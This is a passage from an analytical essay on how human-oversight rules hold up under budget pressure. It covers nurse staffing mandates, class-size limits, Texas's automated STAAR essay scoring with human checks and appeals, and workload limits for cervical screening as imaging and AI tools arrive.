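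The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which wrote the rule, repealed it in December 2025. In *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), CMS argues that the rule took no account of local labour supply and could have forced rural and tribal homes to close. This objection is serious because residents of a closed home lose the attention of its staff and may have to move far from their families. The rule allowed exemptions, but CMS reports that homes still feared closure.

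CMS estimated that repeal would save homes, patients and those who pay for their care about $55 billion over ten years. Of that, $33 billion would come from removing the separate minimums for nurses and aides, $17.5 billion from removing the overall minimum, and $4.3 billion from removing the requirement for a nurse around the clock. The parts of the rule that controlled who provided the care therefore gave opponents the largest saving to cite.

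Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had projected that the rule would save 13,000 lives a year. At an annual cost of $5.5 billion, that is about $420,000 per life, far below the $10 million or more that US agencies usually accept. But many residents are near the end of their lives. If each person saved gained two years, the cost would be about $210,000 per year of life, which makes the case for the rule much less clear. The projection also assumes that adding staff would save lives, which California's experience with hospitals puts in some doubt.

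The repeal took effect on 2 February 2026. Federal rules now require a registered nurse for only eight consecutive hours a day, whatever the size of the home, plus a full-time director of nursing. In a home with 100 residents, eight hours comes to less than five minutes per resident, compared with 33 minutes under the repealed rule. Many homes provide far more than the federal minimum, and many states set their own minimums.

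Some attempts to raise staffing continue. In October 2026 CMS (2026) and the states launched a $275 million programme that offers nurses up to $40,000 in student loan repayment if they work in nursing homes. If every nurse received the full award, the programme would reach about 6,900 nurses, fewer than one for every two homes. Senate Democrats have introduced a bill to guarantee that a nurse is always present. *Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families* (2026), a report by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic minority staff, links the repeal to political donations from nursing home executives. The report is partisan, and the budget savings were reason enough for many legislators to support repeal.

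### Why California's ratios lasted

California's ratios came under similar pressure in late 2004, when Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's administration tried to delay the move from six patients per nurse to five, citing a nursing shortage and the strain on hospitals. The California Nurses Association sued and won, and the tighter limit took effect. During the pandemic winter of 2020–21, the state let hospitals exceed the ratios through temporary waivers, which it ended within months.

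Much of the difference comes from the rules' legal basis. California's legislature had ordered its health department to set ratios, so the governor could not simply put them off. The federal minimum relied on CMS's interpretation of older laws, and the Texas judge found that the agency had exceeded its authority. NICE's guidance was only advice. A slow introduction did not necessarily defeat a rule, since California took more than four years to get from the law to the first ratios. Delay was a greater risk for the federal rule because it depended on the next administration still wanting it, whereas California's law already required ratios.

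It also helped that nurses could see a breach for themselves. A nurse who gets a sixth patient on a general ward knows at once that the hospital has broken the limit, and has a union to tell. An aide in a nursing home, by contrast, cannot tell whether the home is averaging 3.2 hours per resident. Cook and colleagues note that staffing changed even though regulators could at first only demand a plan for improvement. California added fines in 2019. *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes* reports that twelve other states chose weaker laws, which require staffing committees or published staffing figures.

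South Korea's legal minimum of two nurses for every five patients sounds far stricter than California's limit because it counts all the nurses a hospital employs, not just those on duty. If each nurse works 40 hours a week, the minimum provides an average of one nurse on duty for every ten or eleven patients. Even so, only 63% of larger hospitals complied in 2013, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*.

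The same issue arises if a hospital wants monitoring software, or a nurse on a video link, to count towards a ratio. Suppose watching for signs of trouble takes up a fifth of a nurse's time, and software does all of it instead. A nurse with five patients could then take on a sixth without spending less time on each patient's other care. But someone still has to answer the alarm and know what to do, and the switched-off monitors at Stafford show that equipment alone does not ensure this. California's rule counts licensed nurses assigned to patients, so a hospital can't replace a nurse with software unless the law changes. A rule that only required "adequate monitoring" would let the hospital decide whether software was enough, even though the hospital saves money by using fewer nurses.

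Staffing rules are easier to keep when the organisation that pays for the staff also benefits. Queensland's government helps fund the hospitals it regulates, so it gained from the shorter stays that the extra nurses made possible. American nursing homes would have paid for most of the staff the federal rule required, while some of the savings would have gone to Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. CMS estimated that repealing the rule would cost Medicare about $3.3 billion over ten years. Nursing homes would not have received that money, so it gave them no reason to defend the rule.

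## What happens to class-size limits and human marking when school budgets tighten?

Class-size limits are the closest equivalent in schools to nurse-to-patient ratios, and they are also expensive. Cutting the average class from 23 pupils to 15 requires about 50% more teachers. Many American states took on part of that cost after a single experiment.

### The experiment behind the limits

Tennessee's Project STAR began in 1985 with about 6,500 kindergarten pupils in 328 classes at 79 schools. The economist Jonah Rockoff calls it the largest class-size experiment ever. Researchers randomly assigned pupils and teachers to small classes of 13 to 17, regular classes of 22 to 25, or regular classes with a teacher's aide. By the end of third grade, 11,600 pupils had taken part.

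Krueger (1999), in *Experimental Estimates of Education Production Functions*, found that small classes raised test scores by about four percentile points in the first year, and that the lead grew by about a point with each further year. Poor and minority children gained more. Adding an aide to a regular class made little difference. About a tenth of the pupils switched class types in the later grades and many left the study, but Krueger's corrections for this did not change the main results.

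Class-size laws became especially popular after Tennessee's STAR experiment. Chingos (2012), in *Class Size and Student Outcomes*, counts at least 24 states that have required or subsidised smaller classes. But a whole state has to find thousands of good teachers to reduce class sizes, while STAR needed only enough for the extra classes in 79 schools.

### California runs short of teachers

In 1996 California set out to cut class sizes from kindergarten to third grade by about a third, at a cost of more than $1 billion a year. Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, found that smaller classes raised maths and reading scores. But schools filled the new posts partly with inexperienced teachers who lacked full certification, which offset some of the gain, particularly in schools with many poor and minority pupils. An earlier version, *What is the Tradeoff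 Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, reported that weaker teaching cancelled the whole benefit in some schools with mostly black pupils. A rule that sends every AI decision to a qualified reviewer could lead to the same shortage, especially in offices that already struggle to recruit.

California paid districts roughly $1,000 a pupil to keep classes to about 20, and withdrew the money if classes grew much larger. In 2009, during the state's budget crisis, the legislature left the target in place but let districts keep 70% of the subsidy even with 25 or more pupils in a class. A school with 100 pupils could then save money by going from five classes to four, because it would lose about $30,000 in subsidy but no longer have to pay a fifth teacher. In 2013 the state replaced the scheme with a target of 24, which a district and its union can agree to exceed.

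### Florida and New York change the count

Florida's voters put class-size limits into the state constitution in 2002, which should have made them much harder to weaken. The limits are 18 pupils up to third grade, 22 from fourth to eighth grade and 25 in high school. The state first applied them to district averages, then to school averages, and from 2010 to each class. The last step was the hardest to meet, because two third-grade classes of 15 and 21 pupils average 18, but the larger one is over the limit. Education Week (2010) reported that Florida had set aside $20 billion for the phase-in and expected to need another $4 billion a year.

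In November 2010 about 54% of voters supported a return to school averages, short of the 60% required. The National Council on Teacher Quality lamented the result in *Class size reduction a bust in Florida*. The legislature then loosened the rule in other ways. The limits covered only "core" courses, and in 2011 legislators cut the list of these from more than 800 to about 300. They later let "schools of choice" comply on average, and many districts gave that label to ordinary schools.

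It is not clear that pupils lost much when class-size limits were relaxed. In *The impact of a universal class-size reduction policy*, Chingos (2012) compared Florida districts that had to shrink their classes with districts that already met the limits and got equivalent money to spend as they liked. He found that the requirement had little or no effect on attainment. The education researcher Jeremy Finn objected that class sizes differed by only half a pupil to three pupils between the groups, which he considered too little to matter. The small difference makes the study a weak test of small classes, but it is still a fair test of the requirement, because without a mandate schools would usually choose how to spend the money. In a reply, *Reviewing the Evidence on Class Size* (Education Next), Chingos accepts that small classes may be worth their cost for disadvantaged pupils or new teachers.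 Similarly, human review is most useful where errors are common.

A 2022 New York State law that applies only to New York City limits classes to between 20 and 25 pupils, depending on the grade, and sets a rising yearly target for the share of classes that comply. The city risks losing some state aid if it misses the targets. For 2025–26 the target was 60%, and the city announced that it had reached 64%. The NYC Independent Budget Office's *A Slow Start* (2025) points out that this figure left out 10,500 exempted classes, out of 150,700. If none of those met the limit, the share across all classes was about 59.5%. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC officials declare victory on class size caps* (2025), the schools chancellor and the heads of two unions exempted classes at more than 120 schools without directly involving principals.

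Zohran Mamdani voted for the class-size law as a state legislator and promised during his mayoral campaign to carry it out swiftly, but once in office he asked for more time. City officials were counting on the delay to save hundreds of millions of dollars and help close a budget gap, according to Chalkbeat's *NY lawmakers to give Mamdani 2-year extension* (2026). The state moved the deadline for full compliance from 2027–28 to 2029–30 and cut the 2026–27 target from 80% to 70% of classes. In November 2026 the city announced that 73% of classes complied. It would have missed the requirement without the lower target and a change in which classes count, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC says it's meeting class size targets. But there's a catch* (2026).

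The city may now have to give extra pay to some teachers whose classes are exempt from the size limits and remain above them, according to the United Federation of Teachers' *Class size FAQ*. This gives the city a reason to use fewer exemptions, but it also gives the union less reason to oppose them, and pupils in the oversized classes receive no compensation.

The law has probably made many classes smaller, though the changes in counting make it hard to tell how many. Neither Florida nor New York raised the number of pupils allowed in a class. A requirement for human review could weaken in the same way if an agency reclassified most decisions as routine or exempted its busiest offices.

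### Texas gives most of its marking to software

Class-size limits protect teachers' attention in general. Software can replace human markers directly, and Texas has published detailed figures on what happened when it did.

In 2023 Texas redesigned STAAR, the tests its pupils take from third grade into high school, to include six to seven times as many open-ended questions. It hired about 6,000 temporary scorers that year. It then introduced an automated scoring engine, first on a limited basis in December 2023 and fully the following spring, when it expected to need fewer than 2,000 scorers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the Texas Education Agency put the saving at $15 million to $20 million a year compared with human scoring. The agency later gave different figures to The Austin Chronicle, whose *Making the Grade* reports almost 10,000 fewer scorers, down from about 15,000, and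 a net saving of about $9.8 million. In both sets of figures, the number of scorers falls by roughly two-thirds.

Cheaper marking also had a real benefit, which was that Texas could ask pupils to write more. The agency's director of student assessment said it wanted to keep as many open-ended questions as it could, but they took an enormous amount of time to score.

The engine learns from answers that people have already marked, then marks every new answer itself. Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires at least a quarter of answers to go to people as well, and the human mark is final. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives the results for 9.7 million reading and writing answers:

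| Who marked the answer, and why | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Engine alone | 6.95 million | 71.8% |
| Person, because the engine had low confidence | 1.59 million | 16.4% |
| Person, as a random check | 0.93 million | 9.6% |
| Person, because the answer or score was unusual | 0.22 million | 2.3% |

This is a better check than asking someone to approve all 9.7 million marks. The scorers don't see the engine's mark, so it can't sway them as software swayed the radiologists in the experiments on automation bias. The random sample shows how often the engine and people agree on ordinary answers, and the agency reports that every question met its standards on that sample.

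The random sample used for the check also left out essays that fixed rules had scored zero, and no person looked at them. The rules gave a zero to any essay with fewer than nine words, or with at least 80% of its text copied from the test. In third grade they applied to about 15% of essays. Most of those essays probably deserved a zero, but if a rule was treating some eight-year-olds unfairly, the sample could not reveal it.

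### What the appeals revealed

Families and districts can ask for a person to re-mark an answer. They pay $50 only if the mark does not rise, and the agency never lowers a mark. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that requests on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 more than 13,300 scores went up, about one for every five requests.

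Of the answers whose scores rose on appeal, the engine had first marked 58% and people the other 42%. If people still marked about 28% of all answers, as in 2024, an answer first marked by a person was nearly twice as likely to gain points on appeal as one first marked by the engine. This is evidence against blaming the software for most of the errors, but it doesn't prove that the engine marks better, because the engine passes its hardest answers to people.

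San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that scores changed for fewer than 0.5% of open-ended reading answers. The agency's defenders can cite this figure, but it isn't an error rate, because almost nobody asked for the other answers to be marked again. The number of requests equalled only 2% of the 3.2 million pupils who took the tests.

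One in five isn't an error rate either, because districts pick the answers they think will go up, and the ban on lowering marks means that ordinary disagreement is recorded only as increases. If a second reader would give 15 answers in 100 a higher mark and another 15 a lower one, the agency would record 15 increases and no decreases, even though neither marker was harsher than the other. In July 2025 a Texas court ruled against districts that had sued over the scoring. The court noted that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agree, but not necessarily which is right.

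In 2025 the Dallas school district submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% came back higher. Nearly 40% rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Across the state, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted went up. Careful markers should rarely differ by four points out of ten, so something probably went wrong with third-grade marking that year, and it came to light because a district paid for rescoring.

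Dallas submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring. The scores on 65% of them did not change, and at $50 for each of those, the district owed about $176,000. At one Dallas high school, scores rose on 22 of 59 rescored tests, and seven pupils moved from failing to passing. The principal doubted that parents there, most of them on low incomes, would have risked $50 themselves. If every unsuccessful request in 2026 cost $50, districts and families paid about $2.6 million for rescoring, which offsets part of what the state saved by hiring fewer scorers.

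A correction can also arrive too late to be useful. In 2025 a problem at the agency kept Arlington's rescored tests out of that summer's school ratings, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. Thirty-eight of the district's schools did not get their higher scores until December.

The state's own review helped more pupils than the appeals did, and nobody had to know about the appeals process or risk $50 to benefit. The Texas Tribune reported that the state gave extra credit to about 27,200 pupils in September 2026, after experts reviewed short typed answers that the original scoring rules had rejected. An expert might, for example, accept "ferst" for "first". The scoring engine had not marked any of these answers, so the review is not evidence against it.

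In Texas, human marking increased after pressure from districts. House Bill 8, passed in September 2025, replaces STAAR from 2027–28 and requires automatic human rescoring of certain reading tests. The Texas Education Agency started early, and since December 2025 it has automatically sent the essays of pupils one point short of the next performance level for human rescoring, according to its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. This uses human markers where one more point would change a pupil's level, but pupils who only just reached a level don't get the same scrutiny. The new tests are due to keep the mix of computer and human scoring, according to the Washington Examiner's *Texas legislature replaces STAAR Test with three new tests*.

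### Requiring a human marker

England's exams regulator chose a stricter rule. Ofqual (2026) restated in January that using AI as the only means of deciding a student's mark breaks its regulations, which define an assessor as a person. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that the rule also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves. Ofqual's original policy did not count software as AI if it applied marking rules set by human experts. The Texas engine learns from marked examples, so it would probably have counted as AI under that policy, although Texas officials resist calling it that.

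Ofqual (2024) revised that policy in July 2026. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association took the revision as a sign that the debate had moved from whether AI belongs in assessment to how to adopt it responsibly.

A ban on AI as the sole marker ensures that a person is involved, but the definition of an assessor sets no minimum time for each answer. The hurried markers in the exam workshop were also working under a rule that required a human check. If an exam board had a person approve every mark but never had anyone mark a sample without seeing the AI's score, it could know less about its errors than Texas does. But Texas lets software decide most marks alone, so a pupil who gives an unusual but good answer has to rely on the engine flagging the answer as uncertain, or on an appeal.

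Classroom teachers rarely have a testing agency's resources for checking marks. In June 2025 England's Department for Education told teachers that they could use AI to mark low-stakes work such as quizzes and homework, provided they checked the results. The government presented this as a way to save time, but the saving depends on how quickly teachers check. A teacher who needs four minutes to mark each of 30 pieces of homework spends two hours marking by hand. Checking the AI's marks for three minutes each saves half an hour, while checking them for 30 seconds each saves an hour and three-quarters.

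Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin, Texas, told the Chronicle that she thought she had used AI to score one set of practice essays, to show pupils how the state's software might judge them. Her district was projecting a $181 million deficit and had proposed deep cuts to school staffing and to planning time, which teachers might use to check such scores. Walker said she would probably rather the state put money into classrooms than pay people to read the tests.

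Larger classes also give teachers more AI marking to check. A teacher with five classes of 25 who spends two minutes checking each AI-marked essay needs four hours and ten minutes for one assignment. With 30 pupils in each class, checking takes five hours.

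## What happened to human checking when machines entered cervical screening?

American laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have a *workload limit*, a rule that caps how many cases one person may check in a given time. Class-size rules, by contrast, limit how many pupils a teacher has but not how much work the teacher checks. A scandal over hurried work led to the workload limit, and laboratories have more or less kept to it through two generations of automation.

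The screening test is the Pap test. A doctor or nurse takes cells from the cervix. A *cytotechnologist*, a laboratory worker trained to recognise abnormal cells, then examines them on a slide under a microscope. If the cells look normal, the laboratory usually reports the result without a second examination. If they look abnormal, a pathologist (a doctor who diagnoses disease from cells and tissue) decides the final result. Abnormal results range from slightly atypical cells to high-grade changes, which need prompt follow-up because they can turn into cancer.

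A *false negative* is a slide with abnormal cells that the laboratory reports as normal. The patient is reassured, and the disease can progress until another test finds it. Most slides are normal, which makes the abnormal ones easier to miss (the low-prevalence effect).

### Paid by the slide

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation by Walt Bogdanich into laboratories that misread Pap tests. One headline described "Pap mills" whose screeners had an "incentive to rush". *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) credits that headline with opening the way to federal regulation. The pathologist Ann Moriarty told Paxton that some laboratories at the time paid cytotechnologists by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

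California law already barred laboratories from asking anyone to read more than 75 slides a day. Cytotechnologists could still volunteer to read more, so many laboratories got round the limit by paying by the slide. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* quoted an estimate by the president of the state's cytotechnologists' association that about 150 people in the Los Angeles area held two cytotechnology jobs and averaged 150 to 250 slides a day. The newspaper also interviewed Loretta Embree, whose tests had come back normal for four years. She said a pathologist had since told her that three of the slides should have been classed as abnormal.

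Full-time salaries started at roughly $14,000 to $26,000, and about a fifth of the posts in California were vacant. Higher salaries might have filled them, but piece rates got existing staff to read more slides. The head of one large company, Cancer Screening Services, asked why anyone would hire a slower reader when another could reliably read 80 slides a day.

Her company did more checking than some of its competitors. Its supervisors rechecked a tenth of the slides that each cytotechnologist had called normal, and found that 5% to 6% of those results were wrong. The company processed 855,000 tests a year. If it called nine in ten of them normal, about 40,000 of those results would be wrong each year at that rate, and rechecking a tenth of the slides would correct only a tenth of the errors.

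### A hundred slides a day

Congress held hearings in the spring of 1988 and passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) that year, and the detailed rules followed in 1992. CMS's *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009) gives this history. A cytotechnologist may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours and must have at least eight hours to examine that many. That is 12.5 slides an hour, or 4.8 minutes each.

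The limit applies to the person rather than the laboratory, so cytotechnologists can no longer exceed it by taking a second job. It is also lower for shorter shifts, so someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50 slides. Supervisors must set a personal limit for each cytotechnologist, based on accuracy, and reconsider it every six months. Laboratories must also rescreen 10% of the slides they called normal.

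Gutierrez (2016) attributed the figure of 100 to expert opinion in *Cytology Workload Issues*, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) talk. Moriarty told Paxton that the original numbers had no scientific backing. Although the government had good reason to think that 200 was too many, it had no evidence that 100 was low enough.

CLIA also required individual cytotechnologists to be tested, under normal working conditions as far as practicable. The 1992 rules allowed two hours for ten slides, or 12 minutes a slide, which is two and a half times what people might get at work. Two consumer groups sued in 1993, and after a court ruled in their favour, the government proposed cutting the test to 45 minutes. Nearly all of the roughly 760 comments opposed the change. Some objected that the workload limit was a maximum and not a target, and others said that test slides contain far more abnormalities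 than ordinary work. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1996, and the government withdrew its proposal in 2000. The test can therefore show whether people recognise abnormal cells when they have plenty of time, but not whether they do so at the legal maximum pace.

### The imager doubles the limit

Automation changed what the cytotechnologist looks at. The ThinPrep Imaging System, which the FDA approved in 2003, scans each slide and picks out the 22 small areas, called fields of view, most likely to contain abnormal cells. If all 22 look normal, the cytotechnologist may report the slide as normal without examining the rest. If any looks suspicious, the cytotechnologist must review the whole slide manually. FocalPoint GS, approved in 2008, works the same way with ten fields.

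The FDA set the maximum at 200 slides a day for ThinPrep and 170 for FocalPoint. The limit of 200 is close to the quotas that had caused the scandal, although screeners now have much less of each slide to look at.

The pathologist Tarik Elsheikh examined the evidence for these limits, which came from the manufacturers' trials, for a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology. The fastest person in the ThinPrep trial screened about 121 slides a day in 4.2 hours, which the manufacturer scaled up to 230 for an eight-hour day, according to Elsheikh (2012) in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*. Scaling up assumes that people are as quick in the eighth hour as in the first. At the one site where people screened for nearly a full day, they averaged 109 slides. In the FocalPoint trial, nobody screened for more than five hours.

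The trials also left out much of the computer work for each slide. Screening 200 slides in eight hours allows 144 seconds per slide. Elsheikh estimates that handling the slide takes 48 seconds, and checking the patient's details and entering the result takes another 43. That leaves 53 seconds to examine 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field. At 100 slides a day, 197 seconds would remain. Doubling the number of slides cuts the time for looking at cells by almost three-quarters, because the other tasks still take 91 seconds per slide.

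For several years nobody had settled how to count a slide that got both kinds of review. Inspectors from CMS, which enforces CLIA, counted one way. Inspectors from the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, accepted up to 200 imaged slides as long as the laboratory recorded manual work separately. In July 2010 the FDA published a formula that all three bodies accepted, with a total of no more than 100:

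| What the cytotechnologist examines | Counts as | Time this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

If a share f of the imaged slides goes on to a full review, the most that one person can examine in a day is:

100 / (0.5 + f)

The maximum is still 200 if no slides get a full review, but it falls to about 143 if a fifth do and to 100 if half do. The formula therefore lowered the limit in practice for laboratories that fully reviewed many slides.

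A slide that gets a full review uses three times as much of the day's allowance as one that the cytotechnologist passes after 22 fields. That may fairly reflect the time each takes, but a cytotechnologist under pressure to finish a certain number of slides can do so by passing doubtful ones without a full review.

Gutierrez reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later timed 102 cytotechnologists and found a median time for a full manual review close to the 4.8 minutes the rule assumes. In his talk, he also suggested personal weights, which the software would update from each person's work over the previous two to four weeks. If the weights depended on speed alone, people who hurried would get a higher limit, though the proposal included possible bounds on how far the weights could move.

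### How the limit is enforced

Robert Bredt, who oversaw inspections in one region for the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that supervisors gave between 95% and 99% of cytotechnologists the maximum limit. The rules, which are meant to prevent cursory checking, require supervisors to base each limit on the person's own accuracy. It is unlikely that nearly everyone is accurate enough for the maximum, so in many laboratories the personal limit had probably become a formality.

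Bredt also said that he had never seen a laboratory catch its own staff screening too fast. He found the breaches himself, with a calculator, which surprised the laboratory. Most laboratories checked that nobody had examined more than 100 slides in a day, but not how many hours the work had taken. Someone who examines 60 slides in four hours is under the daily limit but ten over the limit for four hours. When inspectors find a breach, the laboratory has to rescreen every slide that person examined that day.

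These are one inspector's impressions from 2010. Software can do some of this work. *Informatics applied to cytology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2008) describes systems that stop people from signing out more cases once they reach their daily limit. Such a system can enforce the hourly pace only if the laboratory records hours honestly, and in 2024 inspectors were still citing laboratories for failures in recording slides and hours.

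Moriarty considers workload limits one of the main reasons why the quality of screening has improved since 1988. She doesn't quantify their effect, but the limits outlawed the old quotas of more than 200 manually screened slides. They did less to stop laboratories from treating the maximum as normal. Moriarty had heard rumours of employers who told staff to finish 200 imaged slides before going home, though she knew of nobody who did this. Hologic (2021), which makes ThinPrep, warns in its manual that the daily maximum is only an upper limit and never an expectation.

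### What happens when people speed up

The best evidence on speed comes from an Indianapolis laboratory's study of how fast its staff could work with ThinPrep without losing accuracy. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) followed three cytotechnologists for eight weeks as they examined 9,667 slides. The cytotechnologists worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them for about 15% more but stressed that this was not a quota. The cytotechnologists' colleagues rescreened every slide.

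| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides a day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes a slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides that got a full manual review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides with abnormal findings | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Share of abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The rise in missed abnormalities is the most alarming result but also the least certain. There were 11 misses at the usual pace and 21 at the fastest, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.08). The paper also reports a P value below 0.01, calculated after tripling the misses because rescreening probably finds only about 30% of them. The true number of misses may well be three times as high, but multiplying the counts adds no evidence that the difference is real.

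The fall in abnormal findings is better supported. The paper reports a drop from 10.4% to 8.3% at the fastest pace. The three screeners' individual records combined give 8.6% instead, but even that smaller drop would be unlikely to arise by chance. Among the slides they called atypical, the share that tested positive for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, rose from 48% to 59%. This suggests that the screeners had begun to report only the clearer cases.

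Interviews afterwards support that reading. Nobody had imposed a quota, but all three had set their own, and two used a timer. They stopped looking beyond the 22 fields, treated minor changes as normal, and no longer asked colleagues about difficult slides because it took too long. Sometimes they could not tell whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They felt guilty about thinking less about the patients, and said they could not work like this routinely.

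The pace at which these three people began to find fewer abnormalities was just within the legal limit. Under the 2010 formula, their fastest phase works out at about 83 slides in 6.7 hours of screening, and the legal maximum for that time is 84. Their usual pace works out at 66.

The study had only three participants and no comparison group. The participants also knew that colleagues would rescreen everything, which may have made them less careful. A second study of the same design, by Levi, Elsheikh and others, followed three people using FocalPoint at a different laboratory. As their workload rose from 77 to 114 slides a day, full reviews fell from 38% of slides to 19%, and abnormal findings from 15.5% to 10.5%. Elsheikh's presentation also reports a significant rise in missed abnormalities, but its figures for the size of that rise contradict each other.

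The machines did not cause this. When a hospital in Pittsburgh introduced ThinPrep, high-grade findings rose from 0.60% to 0.68% of tests, according to Chivukula, Saad and colleagues (2007) in *Introduction of the Thin Prep Imaging System™ (TIS)*. An Australian study of 55,164 women, reported by Imaging Technology News, found 1.3 more high-grade cases per 1,000 women with the imager than with the conventional test.

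Workload could explain why some laboratories gained and others did not. A review by Andrew Renshaw and Elsheikh, summarised in Elsheikh (2015), compared studies by the number of slides people examined a day, counting every slide as one. The imager consistently helped people find more high-grade changes when they examined between 60 and 103 slides a day, but not when they examined more than 103. A laboratory can use the time the imager saves to find more disease or to examine more slides, and past a certain speed the extra slides cancel the gain in accuracy.

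Elsheikh adds that in most false negatives, the machine had selected at least one field containing abnormal cells, but the cytotechnologist did not catch them.

### A lower limit that stayed advice

In September 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology's task force, which Elsheikh chaired, recommended that a laboratory's average not exceed 70 slides a day under the FDA's formula. If a fifth of the slides get a full review, this limit allows 100 actual slides a day, compared with the legal maximum of 143. The task force also recommended no more than seven hours of screening a day, with proper breaks, and a full review of at least 15% of imaged slides or twice the rate of abnormal results, whichever was higher.

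The minimum share of full reviews matters as much as the cap of 70. Without the minimum, a laboratory could stay under the cap by reviewing fewer slides in full, which is partly how the cytotechnologists in Indianapolis had become faster.

The main professional societies endorsed the recommendations, and federal advisers discussed them in February 2012. CDC's *Automated Cytology Workload Questions for CLIAC Consideration* (2012) asked the advisers how to tell whether the maximum workload was appropriate and what effect lowering it might have. Gill, an independent consultant, argued in the comment *Automated Cytology Workload* (2012) that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that changing the number would not be enough.

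The federal maximum is still 100. There was little evidence for a lower one, since the two studies that followed people as they sped up involved six people in total. Elsheikh noted that few laboratories could spare three or four people from normal duties for months to run more. A survey of 31 laboratories also suggested that most were far below 200 slides a day. All the hospital laboratories averaged 100 or fewer, and 88% of the others averaged 120 or fewer. However, the large commercial laboratories, where cost pressure is probably strongest, hardly took part.

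New York is now moving in the opposite direction. The state has limited cytotechnologists to 80 Pap slides a day, or up to 96 if they are experienced and accurate and have the laboratory director's written approval. New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposes to raise the cap to 100 for everyone and delete the rule on exceptions. Laboratories would still have to assess cytotechnologists every six months and set individual limits, but Bredt's account suggests those limits tend to rise to the maximum.

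### AI chooses the cells

Hologic's Genius system, which the FDA authorised in 2024, replaces the microscope with a screen. It photographs the whole slide, and an AI model selects the cells that matter most and displays them in a gallery beside the full image. The cytotechnologist must look at every picture in the gallery, can move to any other part of the slide, and should go back to the glass slide when in doubt.

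According to Hologic's *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), a case reviewed with the AI counts as half a slide towards the limit, and one that also gets a full manual review of the glass counts as 1.5. One person may therefore review up to 200 AI cases in eight hours, the same maximum as for ThinPrep in 2003.

In the company's trial, teams at four laboratories examined 1,994 slides both by microscope and with the Genius AI system. They caught 81.5% of slides with high-grade changes or cancer with the AI, compared with 74.0% by microscope. The share of other slides wrongly flagged at that level also rose, from 2.8% to 5.2%. Results varied widely between laboratories. At one, the teams caught fewer of all abnormal slides with the AI (87.7%) than without it (93.2%).

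Hologic also reports that cytotechnologists' speed had almost no relation to the share of abnormal slides they caught, although the median time per case ranged from 46 to 148 seconds across 12 people. But this compares quick people with slow people, and the quick ones may be more skilled. The Indianapolis study examined what happens when the *same* person speeds up, which is the change a manager can impose. About 36% of the slides in Hologic's trial were abnormal, so its participants had much more reason to stay alert than anyone doing routine screening.

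In *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (2026), Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues analysed 512,177 Pap tests from routine practice at ProPath, a large Dallas laboratory that switched from ThinPrep's imager to Genius in August 2024. One of the five authors works for Hologic.

| Daily average | Before Genius | After Genius |
|---|---|---|
| Cytotechnologists at work | 10.4 | 8.1 |
| Cases per cytotechnologist | 74.5 | 94.7 |
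| Pathologists at work | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Cases per pathologist | 24.5 | 47.3 |

The laboratory's cytotechnologists reviewed about the same total number of cases each day, even though there were about a fifth fewer of them. Normal results also reached sign-out about 14 hours sooner. Needing fewer staff is a real benefit for a laboratory that struggles to recruit.

How much of the increase came from the AI is less clear. The paper reports that eight cytotechnologists who worked throughout the period handled 53.5% more cases a day, but this is the average of their individual increases, and their combined output rose by 41%. The combined output of the four most experienced, who also had other duties, rose by only 11%, while the four newer ones nearly doubled theirs. The newer ones would probably have become faster with the old system too, as the paper acknowledges.

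Abnormal findings rose from about 49 to 64 per 1,000 tests. This is mildly reassuring, because a fall would have been more likely if the AI had made people careless. But 11 of the 15 extra findings per 1,000 were in the mildest category, and findings that suggested high-grade changes or worse rose only from about 5.1 to 5.7 per 1,000. Weatherhead and colleagues did not compare the results with biopsies, so they cannot tell how many of the extra findings were real disease. They also cannot tell how many abnormal slides the laboratory missed before or after the change, and it could have missed more of the serious ones even while reporting more abnormalities.

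ProPath's senior cytotechnologists rescreened about 13% of all cases for quality control, examining the whole glass slide under a microscope. They could therefore find abnormal cells that the AI had left out of its gallery, as well as ones that a colleague had overlooked. The paper's results do not include the number of missed abnormalities they found.

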